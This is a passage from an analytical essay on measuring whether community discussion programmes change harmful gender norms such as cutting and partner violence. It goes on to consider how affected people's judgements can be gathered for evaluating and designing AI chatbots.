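A woman can live with the effects of cutting without knowing what caused them. A woman who was cut in infancy and has a difficult birth at eighteen has no obvious reason to connect the two, particularly if every other mother she knows was also cut. Health information can help her identify a harm she has already experienced. The president of the women's group in Diabougou first defended cutting because her older daughters had gone through it "with no problems". She later said that the classes had made her see the difficulties it caused.

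Others apparently gave up cutting without reaching that conclusion. In the 2008 study, several kinds of respondent, especially women, reasoned that outsiders had asked them to abandon an old custom, that they had done so without ever seeing all the disadvantages people talked about, and that they deserved something in return. Some threatened to resume cutting if no help came. For them, stopping seems to have been partly a bargain, and a survey that counted only uncut girls would not distinguish them from the woman in Diabougou.

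When Tostan let people choose the subject, they sometimes named problems quite different from cutting. In the village of Soudiane, the women's first complaint was that they had no toilets, so guests at religious festivals had to relieve themselves in the bush. Elsewhere people wanted wells and mills. This suggests that many villagers would not have put cutting on the agenda themselves, or at least not early. It doesn't mean that cutting was harmless, since people rarely list as a problem something they regard as normal.

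The girls at risk could not speak for themselves either. An earlier study in Kolda had found that 95% of girls were cut before they were five. Tostan and UNICEF did hold a two-day forum for older girls before the Karcia declaration, where girls said publicly that they no longer wanted to be cut or forced to marry. Their statement is valuable, although the organisers hoped they would make it.

Because the injury is serious and permanent, Tostan had good reason to raise the subject and explain the dangers. Waiting for villagers to bring it up would have left more girls injured. Organisers of a similar course could still test better than these evaluations did whether it helps people identify harmful norms. They could privately ask each participant, before the health sessions and again afterwards, which customs she would change and why. They could also ask about customs that the course materials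 don't classify as good or bad. If women who had never complained of such a custom began to object to it, and could point to what it had done to them, it would be much harder to attribute their objection to what the course had told them.

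## Measuring whether views changed and whether the verdict can be trusted

Suppose 30% of the young wives tell an interviewer before the sessions that the permission rule is wrong, and 70% say so afterwards. They may mean it, or they may have learnt what the interviewer hopes to hear. They may mean it but still ask before every outing, because their mothers-in-law haven't changed their minds. Even if they stop asking, they may have a poor reason, such as a false rumour that the government will fine households that keep the rule. An evaluation therefore has to check separately whether people's answers have changed, whether their behaviour has changed, and whether their new view is better founded than the old one.

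People's behavior and beliefs don't always change together. Some Senegalese villagers stopped cutting their daughters without becoming convinced that cutting did harm. The strongest trials of group discussion provide a good deal of evidence about what people say, less about what they do, and very little about whether they reason better.

### Community discussion in Kampala

SASA! ("now" in Kiswahili) is a Ugandan programme in which trained local volunteers lead conversations in homes, at meetings and after film shows about power and its misuse. The designers began with power because they expected that starting with gender would put many people off.

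Abramsky, Devries and colleagues (2014), in *Findings from the SASA! Study*, tested the programme in eight communities in Kampala. They paired similar communities and drew lots within each pair to decide which would get SASA! first. They surveyed 1,583 residents before the programme and 2,532 four years later. Elections and a police ban on gatherings interrupted the work, so the communities received only about 2.8 years of it.

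| Answers at the second survey | SASA! communities | Comparison communities | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who think a man has good reason to hit his wife in at least one situation | 32% | 59% | 0.54 (0.38 to 0.79) |
| Men who think so | 18% | 86% | 0.13 (0.01 to 1.15) |
| Women who think a wife may refuse sex | 90% | 73% | 1.28 (1.07 to 1.52) |
| Men who think so | 97% | 75% | 1.31 (1.00 to 1.70) |
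| Women whose partner was physically violent in the past year | 9% | 22% | 0.48 (0.16 to 1.39) |
| Women whose partner was sexually violent in the past year | 14% | 20% | 0.76 (0.33 to 1.72) |

A ratio of 0.54 means that women in the SASA! communities were 46% less likely to accept the violence, after adjustment for differences such as age. The interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The evidence that women's stated views changed is therefore fairly strong. The best estimate is that SASA! halved physical violence, but with only four communities on each side, the data are consistent with anything from an 84% fall to a 39% rise.

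The men's answers also show how much a question's wording matters. In the comparison communities, 24% of men accepted violence at the first survey and 86% at the second. Their views had presumably not changed that much, because the researchers had rewritten the questions between surveys, suspecting that many men had hidden their views the first time. We can still compare the two groups at the second survey, since everyone answered the same questions, but we can't measure how much either group's views changed.

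The interviewers at the second survey knew which communities had received SASA!, and Abramsky and colleagues accept that men there may have exaggerated their progressive views. They argue that such exaggeration would at least show that people's idea of the local norm had shifted. They are right, and that shift matters for reducing violence, but it is less useful for finding out what the men themselves concluded.

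Women's reports of violence could be wrong in the other direction. Reports of sexual violence hardly changed in the SASA! communities but rose from 11% to 20% in the comparison communities. The researchers suspect that a national debate about marital rape had taught more women to recognise coercion. If so, organisers should expect reports of a harm to rise once a group learns to name it, and they can't treat the rise as a failure unless they have another measure of how often the harm occurs.

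### Stepping Stones and the use of blood tests

Jewkes, Nduna and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of Stepping Stones on incidence of HIV and HSV-2*, used a measure of this kind. Stepping Stones is a course of about 50 hours in which single-sex groups use discussion, role play and drama to examine sex, violence and how men and women treat each other. The researchers randomly assigned 70 villages and townships in South Africa's Eastern Cape to the course or to a single three-hour session on safer sex. The 2,776 participants were mostly still at school. At the start and after one and two years, they answered questionnaires and gave blood for tests whose results did not depend on whether they gave the approved answers.

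The course had no detectable effect on new HIV infections (ratio 0.95, interval 0.67 to 1.35). New genital herpes infections fell by about a third (ratio 0.67, interval 0.46 to 0.97), which suggests some people changed their sexual behaviour.

Men who took the course also reported less violence. After two years, 6.2% said they had been violent to a partner more than once since the previous interview, compared with 9.6% of the other men. Jewkes and colleagues describe this difference as significant, but it falls just short of the usual threshold (P=0.054). At one year, the men who took the course also reported less problem drinking and less sex in exchange for money or gifts, but both differences had disappeared by two years.

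Women on the course reported none of the changes it aimed at. They were about as likely as other women to say that a partner had been violent to them. This gives little reason to doubt the men's reports, because fewer than one in ten participants had a main partner who was also in the study, so the women were mostly describing other men. At one year, 7.2% of women on the course reported sex in exchange for money or gifts, against 3.1% of the others. The researchers think that the discussions may have made such exchanges seem normal. If they are right, facilitators who avoid moralising about a practice can unintentionally encourage it.

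The same problem with partners arose in a later trial that combined Stepping Stones with help in earning a living, for people aged 18 to 30 in informal settlements around Durban. According to *Stepping Stones and Creating Futures Plus*, a 2025 report on a pilot of the next version, men in that trial were less likely to report physical violence two years later, but the women in the trial were not their partners. A trial that recruited couples could compare both partners' accounts, but it would have to protect women whose partners might punish them for what they said.

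### Two and a half years of classes in Haryana

The largest of these trials involved about 14,000 pupils in 314 government schools in the Indian state of Haryana. In *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (2022), Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran randomly chose 150 of the schools to receive 27 classes from Breakthrough, a human rights organisation. In one class, pupils listed who did which chores at home. When the lists showed that women and girls did most of them, the facilitator asked why, and whether it was fair. The class also discussed why women cook at home while men work as restaurant cooks.

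A few months after the classes ended, pupils in those schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on an index of 17 questions about gender. That is about a third of the gap between girls and boys in the comparison schools. In the comparison schools, 35.4% of answers were against equality, compared with 29.9% in the programme schools, so the classes changed about 16% of the answers that would otherwise have been against it. Two years later the effect was still 0.16 standard deviations.

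The researchers worried that pupils would simply learn what outsiders approve of, so before the classes began they gave every pupil a short version of the Marlowe-Crowne scale. It asks people whether they have virtues that hardly anyone has, such as never being jealous of another person's good fortune. Pupils who claimed many of these virtues, and so probably cared a lot about looking good, expressed more support for equality than other pupils did. But Dhar and colleagues found that the classes had about the same effect on them as on everyone else, and the effect among pupils with low scores on the scale was 0.19. If the classes had only taught pupils what to say, we would expect a larger effect on those most eager for approval.

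This is a good check, and cheap enough for most evaluators to copy. But the scale measures a general wish to look good. A boy who freely admits to being jealous may still not want to tell a visitor that his sister should stay at home if he has had two years of classes against that view.

The researchers therefore also looked at whether pupils would take actions that required some effort. They gave girls an application form for a college scholarship, and girls from the programme schools were 3.1 percentage points more likely to send it in, though this could be chance (P=0.07, or 0.13 with different control variables). They also invited all the pupils to phone in and add their names to a petition against dowry that a local newspaper would print. About 15% of pupils in the comparison schools did so, and the proportion in the programme schools was not significantly higher. The petition measured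 willingness to oppose dowry publicly as well as opinion, so pupils who told interviewers that they opposed dowry but did not sign may have been insincere, or they may have been sincere but unwilling to let their relatives see their names in the newspaper.

Boys changed their reported behaviour more than girls did. They said they did more chores, but girls did not report doing fewer. The researchers point out that a boy can decide to start washing the dishes, while a girl can't decide to stop. After two years, the effect on attitudes was also twice as large for boys (0.22, compared with 0.11 for girls), and the researchers suggest that people hold on to a belief more firmly when they can act on it. Behaviour is therefore weakest as evidence of what the people most restricted by a norm believe. If the young wives keep asking permission, we learn little about whether they still think they should.

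### Whether the new view is better founded

All three trials counted movement towards gender equality as success. That is reasonable for a programme that openly promotes equality, but the index would also have risen if the pupils had only memorised the answers. If the scoring were reversed, a course that taught girls to obey their brothers could also show a lasting effect of 0.18.

A Deliberative Poll comes closer to examining people's reasons. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced information and time to discuss it in small groups, and then repeat the survey. Participants therefore don't have to tell the group if they change their minds. *Deliberation for Development* (Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues, 2019), which describes a poll on water, sanitation and food in Tamale, Ghana, explains that repeated surveys show how each person's opinion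 changed without pressure to reach a consensus.

The first Deliberative Polls in Africa took place in July 2014 in Bududa and Butaleja, two districts of Uganda. *Deliberative Polling® in the Bududa and Butaleja Districts of Uganda*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, says that participants discussed how to deal with environmental disasters and population pressure. Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues (2017), in *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa*, report that the samples were representative, that opinions changed substantially for reasons the researchers could identify, and that neither inequality nor polarisation distorted the results. If they are right, people with little schooling can deliberate well on difficult questions. But Fishkin invented the method, so the organisers are assessing their own work. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of discussion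 from that of the briefing, or of anything else that happened in between. Population pressure touches on family size, but people can still reconsider a policy on floods more easily than a belief about how a decent wife behaves.

Organisers can adapt the idea to the young wives without deciding which verdict is correct. Before and after the sessions, they can privately ask each wife what has happened to women who went out without asking, what the best reason for the rule is, and why she supports or opposes it. They can check the first answer against what is known in the village and ask a mother-in-law whether she recognises the second. A wife who becomes better informed and able to state the other side's case has a better-founded view, even if she still supports the rule. Her own reasons are harder to score, because a fluent wife can make weak reasons sound good.

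### When people are wrong about each other

Sometimes an evaluation finds that views didn't need to change. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether women should be able to work outside the home. The vast majority privately said yes but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed, a case of pluralistic ignorance. According to the research network J-PAL, a married woman there was expected to get her husband's approval before taking a job. A man who saw nothing wrong with his wife working might still withhold approval because he feared what other men would think.

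Bursztyn and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of the men how many others supported women's work. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though they had to give something up to do so. Four months later, the men's wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home, which is evidence that a single piece of information changed behaviour.

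Persuasion would have done little for these men. If 80 of 100 husbands approve of their wives working, but each believes that only 30 do, they need to learn the true number. A campaign about the merits of women's work would repeat what the 80 already think. It might even strengthen their belief that few others approve, since people don't usually campaign for what everybody accepts.

Disclosure helps only if private support is widespread. If 90 of the 100 husbands opposed women's work, publishing the count would strengthen the norm and expose the other ten to suspicion. If organisers published only the results they liked, people would soon grow suspicious whenever a count went unpublished. It is fairer to agree with the participants before the count whether to announce it, and to report only totals from groups large enough that nobody can guess who said what.

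Support also depends on the exact question, since a man can approve of women working in general and still object when his own children are small. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh that used the same questions and largely reproduced the underestimation. But when the researchers asked how a mother's work affects her family, they found markedly different patterns.

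This kind of mistake may also help to keep cutting going in Ethiopia. In *Does it Matter What Others Think?*, Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 mothers and fathers in five regions. Parents overestimated how many people nearby supported cutting, and those who overestimated more were more likely to intend it. Yet many parents who said cutting should stop already had a cut daughter and still planned to have a daughter cut. Perhaps they expected their neighbours to reject an uncut girl. Or perhaps some of them privately approved of cutting and didn't want to say so, in which case parents' high estimates of local support were closer to the truth than the survey results. Anyone who wants to announce that most people secretly oppose a norm therefore needs to know first whether those people answered honestly.

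### List experiments

Researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people hold a view they would rather not admit. They randomly divide people into two groups and read each group a list of statements. Both lists contain the same harmless statements, and one also contains the sensitive statement. People say only how many statements they agree with, so the interviewer doesn't know which statements those are.

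Suppose that people who hear the short list agree with 1.9 statements on average and people who hear the longer one agree with 2.4. Because people were assigned to the lists at random, the extra 0.5 must come from the added statement, which means about 50% of people agree with it. If only 30% admit this when the interviewer asks them directly, the gap of 20 percentage points is an estimate of the share of people who hide their view.

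De Cao and Lutz (2015), in *Measuring attitudes regarding female genital mutilation through a list experiment*, used this method in Afar, a poor and remote region of Ethiopia where cutting is illegal but very common. Most of the 848 women and girls surveyed could not read, so each held stones in her right hand behind her back and moved one to her left for every statement she agreed with. The three harmless statements concerned HIV and witchcraft, contraception, and whether couples should decide together how many children to have. The sensitive statement was "A girl should be circumcised".

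The list gave an estimate of 39.2% in favour, compared with about 30% when interviewers asked directly. The 9.2-point gap has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the true gap might be anywhere from about zero to nearly 20 points.

A local organisation had been running a sexual health programme in part of the area. When asked directly, women in its target areas were about 12 points less likely to support cutting than other women. The list estimates showed no significant difference between the two groups. The programme may have taught women to hide their support without changing it. But the programme was not randomly assigned, and list estimates for such groups are imprecise. *Sensitive survey questions* (2018), the published version of the paper, is more cautious. It confirms an overall gap of about 10 points between direct answers and list estimates. But it describes the evidence for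 a wider gap among women in the programme, or among uneducated women, as suggestive and not statistically significant.

In *Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting*, Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues report a similar pattern in another part of Ethiopia. Bertelli, Calvo and colleagues (2025), who ran a list experiment on gender-based violence in Mali, cite both Ethiopian studies as a reason to doubt standard surveys. These results add to the doubts about what mothers told interviewers in Senegal.

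A list experiment can fail too. The calculation assumes that the added statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that they answer honestly about it. A woman who agrees with all four statements has to say "four", which reveals that she agrees with the added one, so she may say "three". People may also find the task confusing. *Using a list experiment to measure intimate partner violence* (2022) reports that among extremely poor women in rural Ethiopia, the list produced lower estimates of violence than direct questions did. Few women would falsely tell a stranger that they had been beaten, so the direct answers were probably nearer the truth.

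Even when it works, the method only estimates a proportion for a whole group, and it needs a large group to do so. In Afar the list estimate was about a third as precise as the direct question, so the researchers would have needed roughly nine times as many women to match it. If 40 young wives took part, with 20 hearing each list, the margin of error would be around 40 percentage points either way, and their organisers would learn much more from a secret ballot.

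### Testing a verdict

Suppose 30 of the 40 wives vote by a show of hands to keep the permission rule. The organisers can't run a trial, but they can check whether the wives reach the same verdict in private, months later, under another facilitator, and once they have better options.

A secret ballot is the easiest check. If 30 wives vote openly to keep the rule but only 18 do so in secret, about a dozen probably voted for it because others were watching. If the secret vote is also 30, the wives probably weren't voting to please each other, provided they believe the ballot is secret. They may still have come to accept the rule, as Jayamma had come to accept her wages.

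The organisers can repeat the ballot after six months and again after a year, since enthusiasm from a good meeting may not last. In South Africa, the men's reported drinking returned to the level of other men's within two years. But how long a view lasts is weak evidence of whether it is right, and the permission rule itself has presumably lasted for generations. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first verdict was shallow. A wife who voted to drop the rule may go back to supporting it because she thought again, or because her husband's family made her life miserable. The organisers should ask the wives who changed their minds why they did.

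Opposite verdicts under two facilitators may mean that one steered her group, but small groups also differ by chance. If opinion among wives in the area is evenly divided, two groups of 12 drawn at random will differ by three votes or more about 30% of the time, whoever runs them. Agreement between the groups is also hard to interpret if both facilitators work for the same organisation and share its assumptions. In Haryana, only two of the 15 facilitators were women, so the researchers couldn't reliably tell whether pupils respond differently to a woman.

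Giving the wives better options, such as childcare and three months in which nobody has to ask permission to go out, is the most informative check and the most expensive. If most wives then go out freely and want the arrangement to continue, their vote to keep the rule probably reflected the consequences they would have faced for breaking it. If they don't, they may just not trust the offer. Similarly, a girl in Haryana whose parents had ruled out college had little reason to apply for a scholarship, however much she wanted to go. A wife may also use the childcare because she wants an afternoon off, not because she has turned against the rule.

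The organisers should apply the same checks whichever way the wives vote. They will be tempted to check only the verdicts that surprise them, but a vote to drop the rule can also come from pressure in the room, a passing mood or a persuasive facilitator, and wives who act on it may face punishment at home. Before the first session, the organisers should write down which checks they will run and what results would make them reopen the discussion.

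## Collecting affected people's judgements for use in AI systems

Suppose one of the young wives asks a health chatbot whether she should wait for her mother-in-law's permission before taking her feverish son to the clinic. Telling her to go now may get her into trouble at home, while telling her to ask first supports the rule. If the chatbot only describes dangerous fevers, it avoids the question of permission, but she may keep waiting while her son gets worse. The developers therefore influence what happens even if they never think about the rule.

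Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of human writing to predict the next word. If most of that writing treats it as normal for a wife to ask permission, the model will tend to do the same. Developers then pay raters to compare the model's answers and train it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer, which adds the raters' norms to the writers'. Neither step separates norms that people endorse from norms they merely put up with. The young wives have probably written very little of the text. Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Akal Badi ya Bias* that most text online is in English, and that social media users in India are mostly city people. Developers would have to ask the wives to find out which norms harm them.

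Participatory design, the idea that people should help design technology that affects them, began in Scandinavia in the early 1970s, when computer scientists worked with trade unions whose members feared that computers would take away their skills and their control over their work. In Norway, Kristen Nygaard helped the Iron and Metal Workers' Union study the systems that employers were planning. In the 1980s, researchers in the Utopia project and newspaper typographers tested mock-ups of page-layout tools before the tools were built. The unions could also bargain with employers over the results, which people who label sentences for AI systems usually can't do.

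AI projects now call very different activities participatory. Participants may judge a norm they live under, judge something a model has written, or only supply examples for others to use. In most projects, the researchers choose the subject, and often the categories too.

### Two field studies in Uttar Pradesh

Hada and colleagues wanted a collection of Hindi sentences that show gender bias, to help developers detect it. They first used software to search 10 million Hindi sentences, mostly from news sites and similar sources. They retrieved the ones closest in meaning to biased English sentences, but only about 20% of those they checked were biased. When they searched for adjectives associated with women, at best 3% of the results were biased. They therefore turned to women in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh.

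In Lucknow district, 14 women aged 18 to 24 attended a workshop in Hindi. The Milaan Foundation, an Indian organisation that works on women's empowerment, wrote the workshop's modules. Most of the women were studying for a degree and had already taken part in the foundation's activities. The subject was hard to name because Hindi has no exact word for "bias". The usual words mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion.

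In one exercise the women made up stories about two frogs. They tended to describe the female frog as afraid, weak or unsure and the male frog as brave or curious, although some called him stupid or concerned only with looking courageous. When they acted out everyday scenes in pairs, about three-quarters of the pairs chose to show men and women as equals. Those who showed unequal roles warned the others that this was how their parents or neighbours would behave. By the end the group had produced more than 80 sentences illustrating gender bias but had failed to agree on a definition, mainly because everyone was tired.

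The frogs seem to have worked much like Freire's pictures, by bringing out the women's assumptions indirectly. The scenes are harder to interpret, because the women may have been rethinking men's and women's roles, or they may have known what an organisation that campaigns on gender bias would like to see. They drew on norms they live under, and by listing a remark as biased they also criticised it. But Milaan and the researchers had already decided that gender bias was the problem to look for, and the group never worked out which norms did the most harm or what to do about them.

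The second study took place in Kannauj district, where 15 women from low-income backgrounds each worked alone on an app. About a third had not passed the tenth grade, and nearly all belonged to a marginalised caste. The researchers had used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, to generate 2,000 English sentences, most of them deliberately biased, and people then translated these into Hindi. Each woman received 261 sets of four sentences and had to pick the most and the least biased sentence in each.

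Agreement among the women was about 0.08, which Hada and colleagues interpret as random answering. It rose only to 0.11 after the researchers removed answers given in under 30 seconds. In 30% of cases, a woman chose the same sentence as both most and least biased. Two random choices would match a quarter of the time, so the figures are about what we would expect from guessing.

Interviews suggested that this was because many of the women couldn't follow their two hours of video training, and because they found the formal Hindi difficult or the sentences nonsensical. The women were often right about the sentences. Native speakers who reviewed the collection found that about 30% of it didn't suit rural India. Some sentences had no clear meaning, such as "the country discovered new land", and others mentioned cowboys, dating or Thanksgiving. A newer model would probably write more natural Hindi,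 but it could still write about situations that these women never encounter.

The studies can't show that discussion works and solitary rating doesn't, because almost everything else differed too. The Lucknow women were mostly students who already knew the organisation and the subject, and they wrote their own sentences. The Kannauj women had less schooling and worse training, and they were given machine-written sentences about another country. The researchers also measured different things in the two places. Nobody in Lucknow had to rank anything, and when the group there tried to agree on a definition, it also failed.

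In a fair test, researchers would give women from the same villages the same training and the same locally written sentences, draw lots to decide who discusses the sentences before rating them, and have everyone rate them in private. Higher agreement in the discussion groups might still only mean that the women had copied one another, so the researchers would also need to ask each woman for her reasons.

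The Kannauj women judged only how biased a model's output was. The low agreement here mostly reflects a badly designed task, though low agreement can sometimes reflect a real difference of opinion about a norm. A developer who averaged these ratings and called the result the view of rural women would misrepresent them.

### Letting people write the questions

A later Indian project suggests that people can do useful work alone if the task makes sense to them. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) describe Samiksha, a method for testing health chatbots, which they tried between June and August that year. Karya, the company whose app the Kannauj women had used, recruited 15 people who had worked for it before. Eleven were women, and all but one had at least some university education.

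The researchers first interviewed five civil society organisations about what people ask health chatbots, and turned the answers into eight themes, such as reproductive health and elderly care. The 15 workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Coordinators from Karya trained them, answered their queries one by one and sent back questions that needed more detail.

Many of the questions concern norms as well as medicine. One worker had heard that women who keep wearing jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children, and asked whether it was true. Another asked what to do when the older women at home say to breastfeed straight after the birth but the hospital doctors prevent it. A team of outsiders would probably not think of these questions.

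The researchers' sample questions influenced what the workers wrote, though. After seeing one about snake bites, several workers wrote about rat bites. Another asked why pregnant women shouldn't eat mango or jackfruit, and one worker wrote about papaya. Hamna and colleagues plan to use less specific examples in future. A sample about mothers-in-law could probably prompt similar questions too, and a developer who counted them might overestimate how much the subject worries people.

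Next, 23 people, including 12 of the question writers, judged answers from three language models. They rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded their reasons as voice notes. They also compared answers in pairs and said which they preferred. Two language models rated the same answers, since using people for every test would be slow and expensive. At least in this pilot, the models were a bad substitute for human judges. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human ratings, so they accounted for less than 2% of the variation in those ratings. The human judges were stricter about missing information, factual errors and poor use of their languages.

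None of the four criteria covers what an answer implies about a norm. If a chatbot told the young wife, in clear and friendly Malayalam, that a good daughter-in-law always asks first, an evaluator could object when comparing answers or in a voice note, but the rating form had no place for the objection. A representative of one of the organisations had raised this kind of problem in an interview, arguing that if a woman says her family opposes her taking a training course, a chatbot shouldn't just reply, "It's your individual freedom, just avoid your family," but should take account of her position in the family. That is sensible when the woman has to go on living with her family, but a chatbot that took it too far would help the family get its way.

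In Samiksha, the workers supplied questions from their own lives and judged a model's output, but nobody asked them to judge the norms behind the questions. The organisations strongly influenced the topics, while the researchers chose the final themes and criteria. Several of the organisations cautioned that they couldn't speak for users.

### Rules drawn from reactions to a chatbot

Developers also want general rules for how a model should behave, and some projects collect these from a cross-section of the public. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* mentions Collective Constitutional AI, which took principles from a representative sample of Americans. Other researchers have interviewed people about their values and arranged the answers in a "moral graph". These projects consult people whether or not a particular norm harms them.

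For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held a series of discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) explain in *CALMA* that the STELA researchers prepared sample chatbot conversations on themes they had fixed in advance, then derived rules from the participants' assessments of those conversations.

It helps to start from a chatbot's output because many people who can't say on request what rule it should follow can say what is wrong with an answer in front of them. A group can then discuss what rule the answer broke. Bergman and colleagues conclude that discussing a model's output is a valuable way to bring out views that people hold but haven't put into words.

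Most of the resulting rules called for impartial, factual and thoughtful answers that put things in context. Participants generally didn't want a chatbot to confirm their beliefs or argue with them. *STELA* compares these rules with two sets that AI developers had written for their models. The developers' rules stressed harmlessness, honesty, human rights and deference to human interests, which were less prominent in the community's rules or missing from them.

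This doesn't show that the participants cared less about human rights. People reacting to particular conversations will mostly propose rules about what went wrong in them, and the themes may have given the participants little reason to mention rights. A better test would be to show the participants the developers' rules and ask which they would keep.

Impartiality is also a difficult rule to apply to an oppressive norm. Suppose the chatbot tells the young wife that some families expect her to ask permission and others don't, and that both have their reasons. People whose views machines have often caricatured may well prefer this to a lecture. But the wife's mother-in-law can stop her going to the clinic, and the wife has no similar power over her. An answer that balances their opinions leaves that inequality unchanged. The participants could have meant something more demanding by "proper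 context", such as telling her who can overrule whom and where she could get help. Developers can't tell which they meant from the word "impartial", so they need the discussion behind a rule as well as the rule.

Soni and colleagues tried to let participants set more of the agenda. They recruited students at MIT and professionals from India to assess a chatbot that teaches history. People talked to it about whatever they liked, labelled the values they saw in its answers, and then met to discuss the labels. The MIT group's labels for one answer about Thanksgiving included "factual", "dry", "American viewpoint" and "racially biased". Both groups complained of "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant bias about religion and colonial rule, while the MIT participants meant race and the way the chatbot presented other cultures, so counting labels alone would have wrongly suggested that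 the groups agreed.

This openness has its own drawbacks. Some early participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction", and began to describe values only after the researchers improved the training. The researchers still decided that the chatbot would teach history. Their two groups were a pilot convenience sample, so the study provides little evidence about people with less education or more to fear from speaking openly.

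The young wives could use either starting point. If they first see a chatbot's answer about asking permission, they will have something definite to criticise, but they will also know what the organisers are interested in. It seems safer to let them discuss daily life first, as in the sessions with pictures, and show them the chatbot's answers after they have said what they think of the rule. The organisers could then ask them what the chatbot should say to a wife who shares their view and to one who doesn't.

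### Revising a list of harmful reporting practices

News reports about murdered women often follow norms such as describing the victim's clothes or job, quoting a neighbour who says the killer was a good father, and presenting the murder as an isolated outburst. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) brought together people who study or campaign against such reporting to build a collection of labelled articles that might one day help journalists avoid it. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, mostly activists, journalists and researchers who work on feminicide, the killing of women because they are women.

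The researchers drafted a list of good and bad practices, intending to revise it, from existing guidelines and the work of a co-author who has monitored feminicide in Uruguay for more than ten years. At a first online workshop, 50 people split into groups by language, labelled a few articles with the list, and discussed where it failed. Participants pointed out that photographs can blame a victim as effectively as words, so the researchers extended the task to images. The researchers also added a category for passive constructions that hide the killer, which are common in Spanish-language reports.

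Translation immediately caused problems. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, which in Spanish came across as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give a crime's exact location, partly because countries document crimes differently.

The researchers gave up on a single list for everyone and held separate workshops for 31 people in Spanish and 14 in English. Both groups objected that reports focus on the killer and neglect the victim's story. But the English-speaking group, whose members came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, also discussed terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death". The Spanish-speaking group wanted the labels to follow the legal definitions of feminicide in Latin America.

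Discussion can lead participants to revise both their labels and the definitions behind them. A Caribbean group was reading a Cuban article that said a man had killed his former wife with "several machete blows" in a poor settlement. One participant had marked the phrase as sensationalism. Another argued that naming the weapon also presents the people of a poor neighbourhood as naturally violent, and that reports don't usually treat guns in the same way. The first participant then compared the phrase with the dignified coverage of rich killers in Chile, and concluded that it also belonged under "othering" and that the definition of that category should change. If she had worked alone, the data would have contained only her original label.

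A group in the European session disagreed about graphic detail. Two members thought an article described the murders at needless length, but one of them, a researcher, admitted that such details had helped her recognise how the killer had controlled his partner beforehand. They concluded that the list needed to separate the amount of detail from its tone.

Gao and colleagues aimed for a "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that a group negotiates for a particular purpose and setting, and that is definite enough to build technology with. Group members can accept "othering" as a label for this collection and still disagree about what it means elsewhere. The Spanish-speaking group managed this fairly well, because most of its members came from Latin America and could work out differences country by country. It was harder for the English-speaking group, whose members often shared little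 except the language. One participant from Egypt warned that English-language reports there are usually more progressive than Arabic ones, so reading only the English ones would give the wrong idea.

As with any consensus, a minority may accept a label only because the work has to go on. The researchers recognise this danger and suggest recording people's reasons and confidence so that disagreements remain in the data. Two participants later offered to study the disagreements themselves.

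Of all these projects, this one comes closest to letting people deliberate about a norm. Participants judged how the press treats murdered women in articles by journalists, not in a model's output. The researchers chose the subject and wrote the first draft, but participants brought their own articles, changed the categories, and discussed whether AI should be used in the work at all. One participant hoped that the process would teach people so much about news reporting that the AI system "may ultimately be unnecessary".

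However, they had joined because they already opposed this kind of reporting, and the researchers acknowledge that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. The project therefore shows that such a group can make its criticism more precise, but not whether women who see nothing wrong with these reports would come to share it. Relatives of murdered women might also have different priorities, for instance about whether to print a victim's name.

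The work took a lot of time, and not everyone wanted to do all of it. After the workshops, 28 people were paid to continue labelling articles on their own. They labelled between 1 and 60 articles each and could ask questions in a group chat and at weekly meetings. People who find murder reports distressing can contribute to the categories without reading dozens more, but the finished labels will then mostly reflect the judgements of those who could bear to continue.

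### Principles from restorative justice

Restorative justice aims to repair harm instead of punishing the person who caused it, often by bringing that person together with the people they hurt. The related practice of transformative justice also looks at the conditions that led to the harm. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues worked with American practitioners of both to find or build a language model that could help them without undermining their work. These practitioners reject the norm that a wrong calls for punishment.

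The researchers interviewed nine practitioners with nearly 100 years of combined experience and identified six principles. One is "Violence creates more violence", and another is that existing laws and rules will sometimes get in the way. Six of the practitioners then joined the researchers for a "dreaming session", where they checked the findings, heard a short introduction to AI, and imagined in small groups how technology might help them mediate a conflict. They mostly wanted help with paperwork, such as agendas, emails and statistics for funders. They also thought technology might suggest questions during a mediation or help them reflect afterwards.

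The researchers turned the six principles into 12 criteria for rating a model's answers. An answer does well if, for example, it considers power differences between the people involved, or recognises when going to the police or a university office would make things worse. When the paper appeared in 2025, the researchers were still collecting material for the tests and had not compared any models, so they could not say whether the criteria would work.

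Some of the criteria may need revision. Under one criterion, an answer loses marks for words such as "punishment", "shame" and "should". A model could avoid these words and still propose something punitive. It could also lose marks for telling a practitioner that she should make sure a frightened person is safe before arranging a meeting. Wang and colleagues plan to have raters identify the passages that led to each score, which would help expose such mistakes.

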